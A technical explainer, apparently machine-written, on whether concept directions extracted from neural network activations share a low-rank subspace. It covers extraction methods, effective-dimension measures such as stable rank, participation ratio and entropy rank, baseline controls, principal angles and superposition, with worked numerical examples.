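# Concept Subspaces in Neural Networks: Do Concept Directions Share a Low-Rank Space?

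## What is a concept direction, and when do several share a subspace?

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that goes with some property of a text or image, such as the gender of a noun, the language of a sentence, or the truth of a statement. Measuring how far the network's internal state extends along the vector may reveal whether the property is present, and adding the vector may bring out the property in the network's output. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, usually extract such directions one concept at a time. Many directions from the same network might each take up a dimension of their own, or they might all lie in a shared subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are concepts.

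A neural network computes in stages called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations, which is a point in that layer's d-dimensional activation space. Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The vector has the same length d at every layer, typically several thousand in a large model.

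### How researchers extract a direction

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation over inputs that have the concept minus the average over inputs that lack it: v = μ(with) − μ(without). Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built a direction for logical validity this way. They ran syllogisms through a model, recorded the activations at the last token before its answer, and grouped them by whether the model answered "valid" or "invalid", regardless of whether it was correct. Adding or subtracting the resulting vector at late layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct flipped nearly all of the model's "valid" and "invalid" answers.

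A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained on labelled activations. For a yes-or-no concept, training finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive when the activation h comes from an input with the concept, and negative otherwise. The weight vector w is then used as the concept direction. Because the probe is trained only to predict the label, it can also pick up features that correlate with the concept. For example, if the French texts in a corpus are disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up gender along with the language (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*).

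A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A penalty keeps most of the coefficients at zero. Researchers then name a dictionary vector by looking at the inputs that activate it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known case, a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its coefficient steered the model's text toward the bridge.

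These methods all return arrays of d numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) objects to the common practice of comparing them as if they were the same kind of object. A difference of means is a displacement from one point in the space to another, while probe weights are a rule for turning an activation into a number. If the first coordinate of every activation is doubled, the first entry of the displacement doubles too, but the first entry of the probe must halve to give the same readings. In a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary vectors change as displacements do and the encoder weights change as probe weights do. A set that mixes probe weights with differences of means therefore has no well-defined number of dimensions until someone chooses a geometry that relates the two. A set drawn from one method throughout does not have this problem.

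### The linear representation hypothesis

All this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on toy networks popularized the phrase, and Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis has a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, and a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have already refuted the strong version (days of the week, for example, lie on a circle). The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as one of the features that aren't linear.

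Park and colleagues made the hypothesis more precise by separating three claims that people had treated as one. The subspace claim is that pairs of items that differ only in the concept should differ in the same direction, so the step from "man" to "woman" should point the same way as the step from "king" to "queen". The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept from the activation. The intervention claim is the most demanding, because it requires that adding a suitable vector change the concept and leave other concepts alone.

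The subspace and measurement claims are linked by how a language model scores possible next words. Each word's score is the inner product of a context vector (the final-layer state) with an output vector for that word, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the inner product of the context vector with the difference between the two output vectors. If the differences for all male–female pairs are parallel, the inner product of the context vector with a single gender direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a scale that varies from pair to pair. Intervention requires a vector that has a positive inner product with the gender direction and an inner product of zero with the directions of other concepts that can vary independently of gender.

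Park and colleagues tested the claims on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts: 22 grammatical and semantic relations from a standard analogy set, four translation pairs, and word frequency. They took each concept's direction as the mean of its pair differences and compared each pair's difference with a mean computed without that pair. For every concept except the part-whole relation, the pairs aligned with the direction far better than random word pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. As they added more of a male-to-female vector to the model's state after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, but the odds of "King" relative to "king" stayed the same.

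These results are good, but the proofs apply only to the last layer, where activations interact directly with the output vectors. Lee and colleagues observe that experimenters mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, for reasons nobody has explained. Their larger objection is that "is the hypothesis true?" is not a well-formed question, because a claim of this kind holds or fails for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. They give persuasive examples. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy at telling "my stone" from "your stone", but only 62 to 75 per cent at telling black stones from white. The second result alone would suggest that the representation is not linear. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the problems on one analogy test and fewer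 than 30 per cent on a larger one.

A successful probe shows that a concept is linearly decodable from the activations, but it takes an intervention to show that the network's later computation depends on it. Claims about a single direction are specific to the model, layer and data studied, and claims about many directions also depend on which concepts were chosen. For example, a finding that a hundred directions span only ten dimensions applies to those hundred directions in that model, at that layer and on those data.

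### Span, rank and projection

A small example is enough for the mathematics. Take an activation space of three dimensions and three concept directions, each of length 1:

v1 = (1, 0, 0), v2 = (0, 1, 0), v3 = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The span of a set of vectors contains every vector formed by scaling them and adding the results. A span is always a subspace, meaning that scaling or adding its members gives another member. Here v3 = 0.6·v1 + 0.8·v2, so v3 adds nothing to the span, and the span of all three is the plane of points whose last coordinate is zero. Vectors are linearly independent when none of them can be formed by scaling and adding the others. The rank of a set is the largest number of linearly independent vectors in it, which is 2 for these three directions.

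Suppose the network's state is h = (2, 1, 5), and define the reading on a direction as its inner product with h. The reading on v1 is 2 and the reading on v2 is 1. Together they determine the reading on v3, which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Projecting h onto the plane keeps the part in the span, (2, 1, 0), and removes the remainder, (0, 0, 5), which affects none of the three readings, whatever its size. The overlap between directions also affects control, because adding one unit of v3 to the state raises the reading on v1 by 0.6 and the reading on v2 by 0.8.

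If v3 is instead (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), it still has length 1 and the cosine of its angle with v1 is still 0.6, but the rank is now 3. The reading becomes 4.24, with more than half coming from the last coordinate, and the readings on v1 and v2 are not enough to predict it. The overlap between two directions therefore does not determine whether a whole set shares a subspace.

Exact rank is sensitive to small errors when the directions are estimated from data. If estimation noise had turned v3 into (0.6, 0.8, 0.01), the rank would be 3, even though the third dimension is negligible for most purposes. Researchers therefore tend to report an effective dimension, a graded count of the dimensions that account for most of the variation.

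Exact rank does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch the second axis tenfold, v2 becomes (0, 10, 0) and v3 becomes (0.6, 8, 0). The new v3 is still 0.6 times the new v1 plus 0.8 times the new v2, so the rank is still 2, but the cosine between v1 and v3 has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.07. Yao and colleagues state the general rule that every invertible linear change of coordinates preserves span and exact rank, whereas only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and the usual graded counts of dimension. This matters in practice at least at the last layer, where Park and colleagues show that one can transform the output vectors by any invertible matrix, transform the context vectors to compensate, and leave every next-word probability unchanged. Training on those probabilities therefore cannot favour one set of angles over another, so reporting angles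 there means choosing a geometry, even if unintentionally.

### Two meanings of "concept subspace"

Researchers use "concept subspace" to mean two things. One is the set of dimensions that carry a single concept. This idea goes back to work on gender in word embeddings, which assign every word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News and computed ten differences, among them "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man". The differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses, such as a verb and an exclamation. So they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next, and so on. The first axis explained most of the variance and the second far less, whereas with ten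 random vectors the variance explained fell gradually from each axis to the next. They took the first axis as the gender subspace, but noted that the subspace could have more dimensions and wrote their algorithms to handle that case.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes to earlier work what it calls the linear subspace hypothesis, that all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace and none lies in the complement, the part of the space at right angles to it. For grammatical number in English verbs, the paper reports a one-dimensional subspace that held a large share of the information. It is less certain that a concept has a single correct subspace. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept subspace as the span of some basis vectors, and reports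 that two estimation methods can return different subspaces from which the same concept is equally easy to decode.

The other meaning is the shared subspace, which is the space spanned by the directions of many concepts. The calculation can still be a PCA on a stack of vectors, but each row now represents a different concept, whereas the rows in Bolukbasi and colleagues' analysis were different examples of one concept. A dominant axis among ten gender pairs is evidence that gender is roughly one-dimensional, while one among ten separate concepts would be evidence that the network does not represent them separately. Neither finding implies the other. For example, every concept could have its own clean direction while the whole set had full rank.

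Some concept directions do overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues found average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64 between the directions for logical validity and plausibility (whether a statement is true in the real world). The validity direction barely overlapped with the directions for two control concepts, harmlessness and the relation between a broader and a narrower term, with absolute cosines of at most 0.17. But two directions with a cosine of 0.6 still span two dimensions, so the result shows that two concepts are entangled, not whether a larger set would fit in a few dimensions.

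Park and colleagues found that most pairs of the 27 concept directions they studied in LLaMA-2 were close to orthogonal, which suggests that most of these concepts do not share a low-rank subspace. The exceptions were blocks of overlap among the verb concepts and among the translation pairs. Some of the overlap among translations follows from the definitions. If the directions are computed from a single list of words, French-to-German plus German-to-Spanish equals French-to-Spanish exactly, so the four translation concepts can have rank 3 at most, whatever the network has learned. The near-orthogonality is also somewhat suspect, because Park and colleagues measured it with an inner product chosen to make concepts that can vary independently orthogonal, and Lee and colleagues cite later work in which even random concepts came out nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces.

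### A few shared dimensions, or many independent directions

A network may have a small number of underlying coordinates, with concept directions that are different mixtures of them, as v3 was of v1 and v2. In that case, the number of dimensions should level off as researchers add concepts, a few readings should predict the rest, and steering one concept should move others by amounts one can calculate in advance. Alternatively, each concept may add its own dimension. The number of dimensions should then keep growing with the number of concepts until it reaches d, the most that any set can span, although a network may store more than d concepts as overlapping, nearly orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. Mixed cases are also possible, where related concepts form low-rank families but the families have little to do with one another. The blocks in LLaMA-2 look something like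 this.

Concept directions share a low-rank subspace only if its rank is low relative to the number of concepts. Any twenty directions span at most twenty dimensions, so finding them in a twenty-dimensional subspace is not evidence of shared structure, even if the full space has thousands of dimensions.

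## How is the rank of a set of directions measured?

To measure how many dimensions a set of m concept directions takes up, researchers stack the directions as the rows of an m × d matrix and compute its singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD finds the axis through the origin that captures the most of the rows' total squared length, then the best axis at right angles to it, and so on. Each axis has a singular value σ, and σ² is the squared length it captures. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum. If a few values are large and the rest are tiny, the directions lie close to the space spanned by a few axes, but if the spectrum is flat, no small set of axes comes close to containing them all.

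### Preparing the matrix

Before computing the SVD, researchers must decide whether to normalise the rows by dividing each by its length. Differences of means vary in length, and a direction twice as long contributes four times as much squared length, so a few long directions can dominate the spectrum. Normalising gives every concept the same weight, including concepts whose directions are mostly noise. Statisticians face a similar choice when variables have different scales. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, Del Giudice (2020) accepts either option when the differences in scale are meaningful, but asks researchers to state which they used.

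Researchers also have to decide whether to centre the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row. Standard PCA includes this step, but a plain SVD doesn't. If all the directions share a component, a plain SVD counts it as a dimension, often the largest, while centring removes it. The effect can be big. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied language models' responses are, reports that the mean direction dominates the spectrum of its uncentred vectors. For concept directions, the uncentred count is the number of dimensions needed to contain the directions themselves, while the centred count is the number needed to contain the differences between them.

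Centring also makes the result depend on the signs of the directions, which are often arbitrary. A researcher can define a harmfulness direction as harmful minus harmless or the reverse. Flipping the sign of a row leaves the uncentred spectrum unchanged but changes the average row. For example, two identical directions have a centred rank of 0, but if we flip one, the centred rank becomes 1. Centring is therefore safest when the directions have a natural orientation, such as each emotion minus a neutral state.

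The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero. Because estimation errors almost never line up, the exact rank of m noisy directions is almost always min(m, d), the highest value possible (after centring, at most m − 1), so it is rarely informative. The exceptions come from definitions, as with the translation directions in LLaMA-2. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) describe what all methods for determining rank have in common, which is that they try to tell small eigenvalues that come from a signal apart from large ones that come from noise. (The eigenvalues here are the squared singular values, up to a constant.)

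### One spectrum, several answers

Researchers use several formulas to turn a spectrum into an effective dimension. For example, six directions might have singular values 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The squares are 16, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 24.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of σᵢ above 0 | 6 |
| Variance threshold (90%) | smallest k for which (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / Σσᵢ² ≥ 0.9 | 4 |
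| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 24/16 = 1.5 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 576/276 ≈ 2.1 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² | 3 |
| Entropy rank, unsquared values | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 5 |

One researcher could report that these six concepts occupy little more than one dimension and another that they occupy five of a possible six, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

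The variance threshold is the easiest to explain, but the result depends heavily on the cutoff. In this example, two axes are enough for 80 per cent of the variance, four for 90 per cent and all six for 98 per cent. Del Giudice calls rules like these simple and often arbitrary. Researchers use very different cutoffs. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), for instance, reports 60 to 70 dimensions with a 98 per cent threshold, which cannot be compared with a participation ratio from another paper.

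The stable rank depends only on the total and the largest of the squared values. According to *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), which catalogues measures of this kind, it hardly changes when the matrix changes slightly. But it doesn't reflect how the rest of the total is divided among the smaller values. If the only squared values were 16 and 8, the stable rank would still be 1.5, although the directions would then fit exactly in a plane.

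The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum but gives more weight to large values. If D of the squared singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny value then raises the ratio only slightly.

The entropy rank treats the normalised spectrum as a probability distribution and finds the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. It gives small values more weight than the participation ratio does. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, defined it with unsquared singular values and proved it always lies between 1 and the exact rank. Many later authors square the values first. For example, *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on removing unsafe concepts from image generators, squares them, while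 *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) doesn't. Both papers call the result "effective rank", although in the example above it is 3 with squaring and 5 without.

For the same squared values, the stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the entropy rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives a short proof of the second inequality. The three measures can also differ widely in real data. Del Giudice applied the formulas to 30 personality scores from 617,180 people and got a stable rank of 4.44, a participation ratio of 10.78 and an entropy rank of 17.47. With so many respondents, sampling error cannot explain these differences. He recommends the entropy rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate, and considers the stable rank too insensitive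 for most purposes.

None of these numbers is the dimension of a subspace that contains the directions. In the example, the participation ratio is about 2.1, but the best-fitting plane leaves out 4/24, or one-sixth, of the squared length. Publishing the whole spectrum avoids most of the confusion, because readers can compute whichever measure they prefer.

### What the rows stand for

Researchers apply PCA to at least three kinds of matrix, and can describe each result as "the concepts are low-dimensional". If each row is a concept direction, PCA tests whether the concepts share a subspace.

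If each row is the difference between two matched examples, PCA measures how that difference varies from pair to pair. The grokking paper takes pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, subtracts one activation from the other, centres the differences and computes their entropy rank. The average of the differences is the difference-of-means direction, so centring removes that direction and leaves only the variation around it. A high rank here is therefore compatible with grammaticality having a single clean direction.

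*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies the subspaces that distinguish languages inside a model, uses both kinds of matrix. One method averages the activations for each of 11 languages, centres the averages and takes their SVD, which can return at most 10 axes. The other applies PCA to differences between the activations for the same problem in two languages, and the paper reports results with up to 100 axes. Differences between the 11 averages can account for at most 10 of these, so the rest must describe how the effect of changing the language depends on the text.

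In the remaining version, each row is a word or a text and each column holds its readings on one concept direction. Suppose the directions for size and weight are orthogonal. Large things tend to be heavy, so the readings of ordinary nouns on the two directions will be correlated, and one principal component may explain most of the variance even though the directions span two dimensions. In general, if V is the matrix of directions and C is the covariance of the activations, PCA on the readings uses V C Vᵀ, while an uncentred analysis of the directions uses V Vᵀ. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the activations vary equally in every direction, which makes C a multiple of the identity matrix. A low-rank result for readings may therefore reflect which properties occur together in the world, or in the chosen word list, rather than how the network arranges its concepts.

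### Sample size, choice of concepts, layer and distance

A small set of concepts gives a small effective dimension, and not only because m directions span at most m dimensions. Chun and colleagues show that when the rows and columns of a matrix are a random sample from a much larger one, the usual estimate of the participation ratio follows approximately

1 / estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value,

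where P is the number of rows and Q is the number of columns. In a layer with thousands of dimensions 1/Q is negligible, but 1/P isn't. If the true participation ratio is 50, the formula predicts an estimate of about 25 from 50 directions, 33 from 100 and 44 from 400.

The bias arises because the formula for the participation ratio multiplies some rows by themselves, so Chun and colleagues average only over terms in which the rows and columns are all distinct. On synthetic data with a true dimension of 50, their corrected estimate was close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested the correction on Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low. The correction assumes that the rows are drawn at random from a population, but a list of concepts that a researcher wrote by hand is not a random sample.

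A small sample lowers the participation ratio, but noise in the directions raises it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) analyses each token's average vector across many contexts. These averages contain estimation noise that is about equally strong in all d dimensions, which moves the measured participation ratio towards d. The size of this effect can differ between models, since the variance behind the noise differed by a factor of seven hundred across the paper's training runs. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately, and compute the participation ratio from the covariance between the halves. Errors that are independent in the two halves then cancel on average. For concept directions, one would extract each direction twice, from two non-overlapping sets of examples.

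The measured rank also depends on which concepts are on the list. Ten orthogonal directions of length 1 have a participation ratio of 10. If we add ten exact synonyms of the first concept, the squared singular values become 11 and nine 1s, and the participation ratio falls to 400/130, or about 3.1, even though the span hasn't changed. A list with many near-synonyms can look low-dimensional for this reason alone, and a more varied list can reverse the result. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) found that the effective dimension of the directions separating languages grew considerably with the number of languages, up to half the dimensions of the whole space. Researchers who report how many dimensions "language" occupies therefore need to report how many languages they included.

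The layer matters too, though the evidence concerns activations rather than concept directions. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that the effective dimension of sentence representations rose towards the middle layers and then fell again. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models and found that the pattern across layers depended on the architecture. A rank measured at one layer may therefore not hold at other layers, or at the same relative depth in another model.

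Finally, the count depends on how we measure distance. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. Whitening rescales the space so that the activations have equal variance in every direction, which shrinks the axes along which they vary a lot and stretches those along which they barely vary. This rescaling doesn't change the exact rank, but it can change graded counts greatly. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) states that for any square matrix of rank 2 or more, some invertible transformation brings the stable rank arbitrarily close to 1. Conversely, if we divide each axis in the worked example by its singular value, all six singular values become 1 and every measure in the table gives 6.

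Whitening makes sense for testing whether the concept directions are more concentrated than the activations they came from, but it also magnifies noise along the axes with little variance. Some extraction methods include whitening. LEACE, one of the estimators that Naowarat and colleagues compare, whitens the activations, finds the subspace there, and then maps it back to the original space. For steering, Euclidean distance is often more relevant, because steering adds the vector in the model's original coordinates. Reporting both whitened and Euclidean results takes little extra work.

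### Controls for a low-rank claim

An effective dimension means little without a baseline from directions that have no conceptual content. The weakest baseline is the same number of random directions, drawn uniformly from the whole space. A hundred such directions in 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 98. Almost any set of vectors taken from a real network will have a lower ratio, because activations don't fill their space evenly.

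Random directions with the same covariance as the activations are a much stricter baseline. Suppose the activations at some layer have a participation ratio of 50. Chun and colleagues' approximation then gives a participation ratio of about 33 for a hundred random vectors with that covariance. If a hundred concept directions also have a participation ratio of 33, the covariance of the activations is enough to explain it, and the result is not evidence about the concepts.

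Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns which examples have the concept, extracts a direction for each shuffled concept, and computes the spectrum as before. If the directions are differences of means, the shuffled ones are approximately random vectors with the activations' covariance, but they keep any quirks of the extraction, such as a neutral baseline that all the concepts share. The shuffled directions tend to be much shorter than the real ones, so a fair comparison requires normalising both sets or using only scale-free measures.

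Shuffling matters even more for linear probes. Saglam and colleagues note that any two sets of examples are trivially separable when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and they dropped two subject areas for this reason, each with fewer than 4,000 texts. With so few examples, a probe can fit shuffled labels perfectly on its training data, and its weights look as valid as those of a real concept direction.

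Repeating any of these controls many times gives a range for each singular value. Parallel analysis keeps an axis only if its singular value is larger than the one in the same position from random data, when both sets are sorted by size. Del Giudice lists parallel analysis among the best-performing methods for choosing the number of components.

Reconstructing held-out concepts is a more direct test of a shared subspace. The researcher finds k axes from some of the concepts, collects them as the columns of a matrix U, and computes the share of a new direction v that lies in their span:

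captured fraction = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖².

For a random direction drawn uniformly from the space, the expected share is k/d, which is 0.24 per cent for 10 axes in 4,096 dimensions. Random directions with the activations' covariance will have a higher expected share, so they are again the better comparison. If the axes capture most of each new direction, and clearly more than they capture of these random directions, the subspace also fits concepts that weren't used to choose it.

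The conclusion a test supports depends on which data the researcher holds out. *Beyond Accuracy* measures how much of the difference between two languages its axes capture on held-out mathematics problems. This tests whether the axes work for new text in the same 11 languages. Testing whether they work for a new language would require holding out a whole language. Likewise, success on "happiness" is unsurprising if "joy" stays in the set, so it is better to hold out whole families of related concepts. The result also depends on the method of averaging. *Beyond Accuracy* gives every vector equal weight, and separately reports the ratio of total squared lengths, in which long vectors count for more.

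### Comparing two subspaces

Two sets of concept directions can have the same rank but span entirely different subspaces, so researchers compare the subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀW, where the columns of U and W are orthonormal bases (perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace).

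The average of the squared cosines gives a single overlap score, from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. *Keep It CALM* uses this score for subspaces of equal dimension k and gives its expected value for random subspaces as k/d. This baseline can be high in small spaces. For example, one plane in three dimensions might be spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0 and about 53 degrees, and the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. This is barely above the 0.67 expected for two random planes, which is high because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line.

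If the subspaces have different dimensions, the smaller one may lie inside the larger. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026) divide the sum of squared cosines by the dimension of one of the subspaces, which gives a score of 1 exactly when that subspace lies inside the other. The score is not symmetric, since a line can lie inside a plane but not the reverse.

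Sampling noise makes estimated subspaces look further apart than they are. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance matrices via a partially shared subspace*, calculate the size of this effect for principal components of two independent datasets. Suppose both datasets have the same strong direction, with three times the variance of the background noise, and each has as many samples as dimensions. Their formula gives an expected cosine of 0.5 between the two estimated directions, so two identical directions appear to be 60 degrees apart. If the direction's variance were at most twice the noise variance, the estimates would contain no information about the real direction in the limit of large samples. A researcher who finds a large angle between two concept subspaces should therefore first measure the angle between two estimates of the same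 subspace, from separate halves of the data.

### Numerical rank and functional rank

All the measures so far depend on the sizes of numbers in a matrix. But the only way to find out how many dimensions a model or a task needs is to remove dimensions and test what still works.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) studies attention heads in Llama-2-7b. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's residual stream to another's. Earlier work had identified heads that copy a word's meaning and heads that copy its exact tokens. Multiplying two of a head's weight matrices gives a d × d map that extracts what the head would copy from a given state. Summing these maps over the top 80 meaning-copying heads gives what the paper calls a concept lens, and doing the same for the top 80 token-copying heads gives a token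 lens.

They tested the lenses on word analogies. For example, they applied a lens to the activations for "Athens", "Greece", "China" and "Beijing", computed Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether the nearest word in the task was Beijing. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the concept lens, compared with 47 per cent for the untransformed activations. The concept lens worked best for tasks about meaning, such as capital cities and family words, while the token lens was better for many changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

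Each head's map has low rank, at most 128 in this model, but 80 of them together can span all 4,096 dimensions. The singular values confirmed that both lenses had full rank, so neither strictly projects activations onto a lower-dimensional subspace. Feucht and colleagues then set all but the largest r singular values to zero and repeated the analogies. Accuracy held up for r as low as 256, so these tasks needed at most about a sixteenth of the full rank.

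The number 256 applies to these analogy tasks, at the best layer for each one, with the answer chosen from a limited list of words. A harder task might need more dimensions. The number is also the rank of a map from activations to activations, and a stack of concept directions could have a very different rank. The same method can still be used to find the functional rank of a set of concept directions. One can project them onto their top r axes and check whether the projected directions work as well as the originals for reading and steering the concepts. The effective-dimension formulas can't replace this test, because later layers may not use an axis with a large singular value, or may depend heavily on one with a small value.

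## Can directions be nearly orthogonal and still share a small subspace?

They can, and languages give a simple example. Suppose eight languages, including English, have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Each of the 28 pairs of languages defines a direction, which is one language's vector minus the other's. In 210 of the 378 comparisons between directions, the two pairs have no language in common and their directions are exactly orthogonal. The other 168 comparisons give cosines of plus or minus 0.5. Yet all 28 directions lie in a seven-dimensional subspace, because each of the 21 directions that don't involve English is the difference between two of the seven that do.

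A table of mostly small cosines therefore does not show that every concept has its own dimension.

### Orthogonal, independent, overcomplete and low-rank sets

Orthogonal directions have a cosine of exactly zero. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d of them, and each one adds 1 to the rank. Linearly independent directions also add 1 to the rank each, but they can be at any angle, even one degree apart. Unlike linear independence, orthogonality depends on the choice of inner product. Some inner product makes all the directions in a set orthogonal if and only if the set is linearly independent.

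In a d-dimensional space, more than d directions cannot all be linearly independent, but they can all be nearly orthogonal, with every pairwise cosine close to zero. Such a set is called overcomplete if it spans the space. A set is low-rank if it spans far fewer dimensions than it has members. Directions can also be nearly orthogonal within a small subspace. For example, a hundred directions can fit into a 50-dimensional subspace of a network's 4,096 dimensions with a typical cosine of 0.1.

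### Superposition

Superposition, in which concepts outnumber dimensions, causes interference. McCormick (2025) illustrates this by storing a stereo's bass, volume and treble settings in two dimensions. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. For settings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, multiplying each direction by its setting and adding the results gives the point (0.33, 0.15). The inner products of this point with the three directions are 0.35, −0.10 and −0.25, which are far from the original settings. Each inner product is the true setting plus the other settings multiplied by the cosines, so the one for bass is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35.

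If only the bass is on, at 0.8, the readings are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Replacing the negative readings with zero recovers the settings exactly. Superposition works when concepts are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any one input.

Random directions are usually closer to orthogonal in higher dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 25 random directions are active at strength 1, they typically change the reading on another direction by about √25/64, or 0.08. If a thousand are active, the change is about 0.5.

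The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. The probability that two random directions have a cosine beyond ±ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A set of m directions has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs beyond ±ε is less than one as long as m is at most exp(dε²/4). Some set of that size must therefore have no such pairs. In 4,096 dimensions, ε = 0.1 allows at least 28,000 directions, and ε = 0.2 allows at least 6 × 10¹⁷. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.3, so it guarantees nothing useful.

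This account does not predict which concepts overlap. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* criticizes it for this, arguing that the position of each vector matters, whereas positions would be arbitrary if any nearly orthogonal arrangement would do. A shared low-rank subspace would be one kind of structure that superposition doesn't explain.

### From cosines to effective dimension

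For directions of length 1, the cosines determine the participation ratio. Stack m such directions as the rows of a matrix V, without centring. The squared singular values of V are the eigenvalues of VVᵀ, an m × m table of all the cosines. The eigenvalues sum to m, because each of the m diagonal entries is 1. The squares of the eigenvalues sum to the same total as the squares of all the entries, which is m from the diagonal plus m(m − 1)q from the rest, where q is the mean squared cosine between different directions. Therefore

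participation ratio = m² / (m + m(m − 1)q) = m / (1 + (m − 1)q).

For 171 directions, the formula gives:

| Root-mean-square cosine | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 (exactly orthogonal) | 171 |
| 0.016 (random directions in 4,096 dimensions) | 164 |
| 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 |

If the typical cosine across the whole set is 0.1, the effective dimension falls by almost two-thirds, even though two directions with that cosine are 84 degrees apart. As m grows, the participation ratio approaches 1/q, so with a typical cosine of 0.3 it cannot exceed about 11, however many concepts researchers add. In the language example, q is 1/9 and the formula gives 28/(1 + 27/9) = 7, which is also the exact rank.

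The formula uses the mean squared cosine, q, but researchers often report a heatmap or the mean absolute cosine instead. A few large cosines can contribute most of q even when the rest of the heatmap looks close to zero.

Sets of directions with the same participation ratio can also have very different structures. Suppose every pair among the 171 has a cosine of exactly 0.3, because each direction combines one shared vector with a part of its own. The participation ratio is 10.5, but one eigenvalue is 52 and the other 170 are all 0.7, so it takes 147 axes to capture 90 per cent of the squared length. Centring removes the shared vector and raises the participation ratio to 170. A different set of 171 directions, spread almost evenly through 11 dimensions, has nearly the same typical cosine, but 11 axes capture all of its squared length. The cosine formula is a quick check for shared structure,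 but identifying the kind of structure requires the full spectrum.

The formula also gives a lower limit on overlap. The participation ratio cannot be larger than the rank r, and rearranging that inequality gives the Welch bound:

q ≥ (m − r) / (r(m − 1)).

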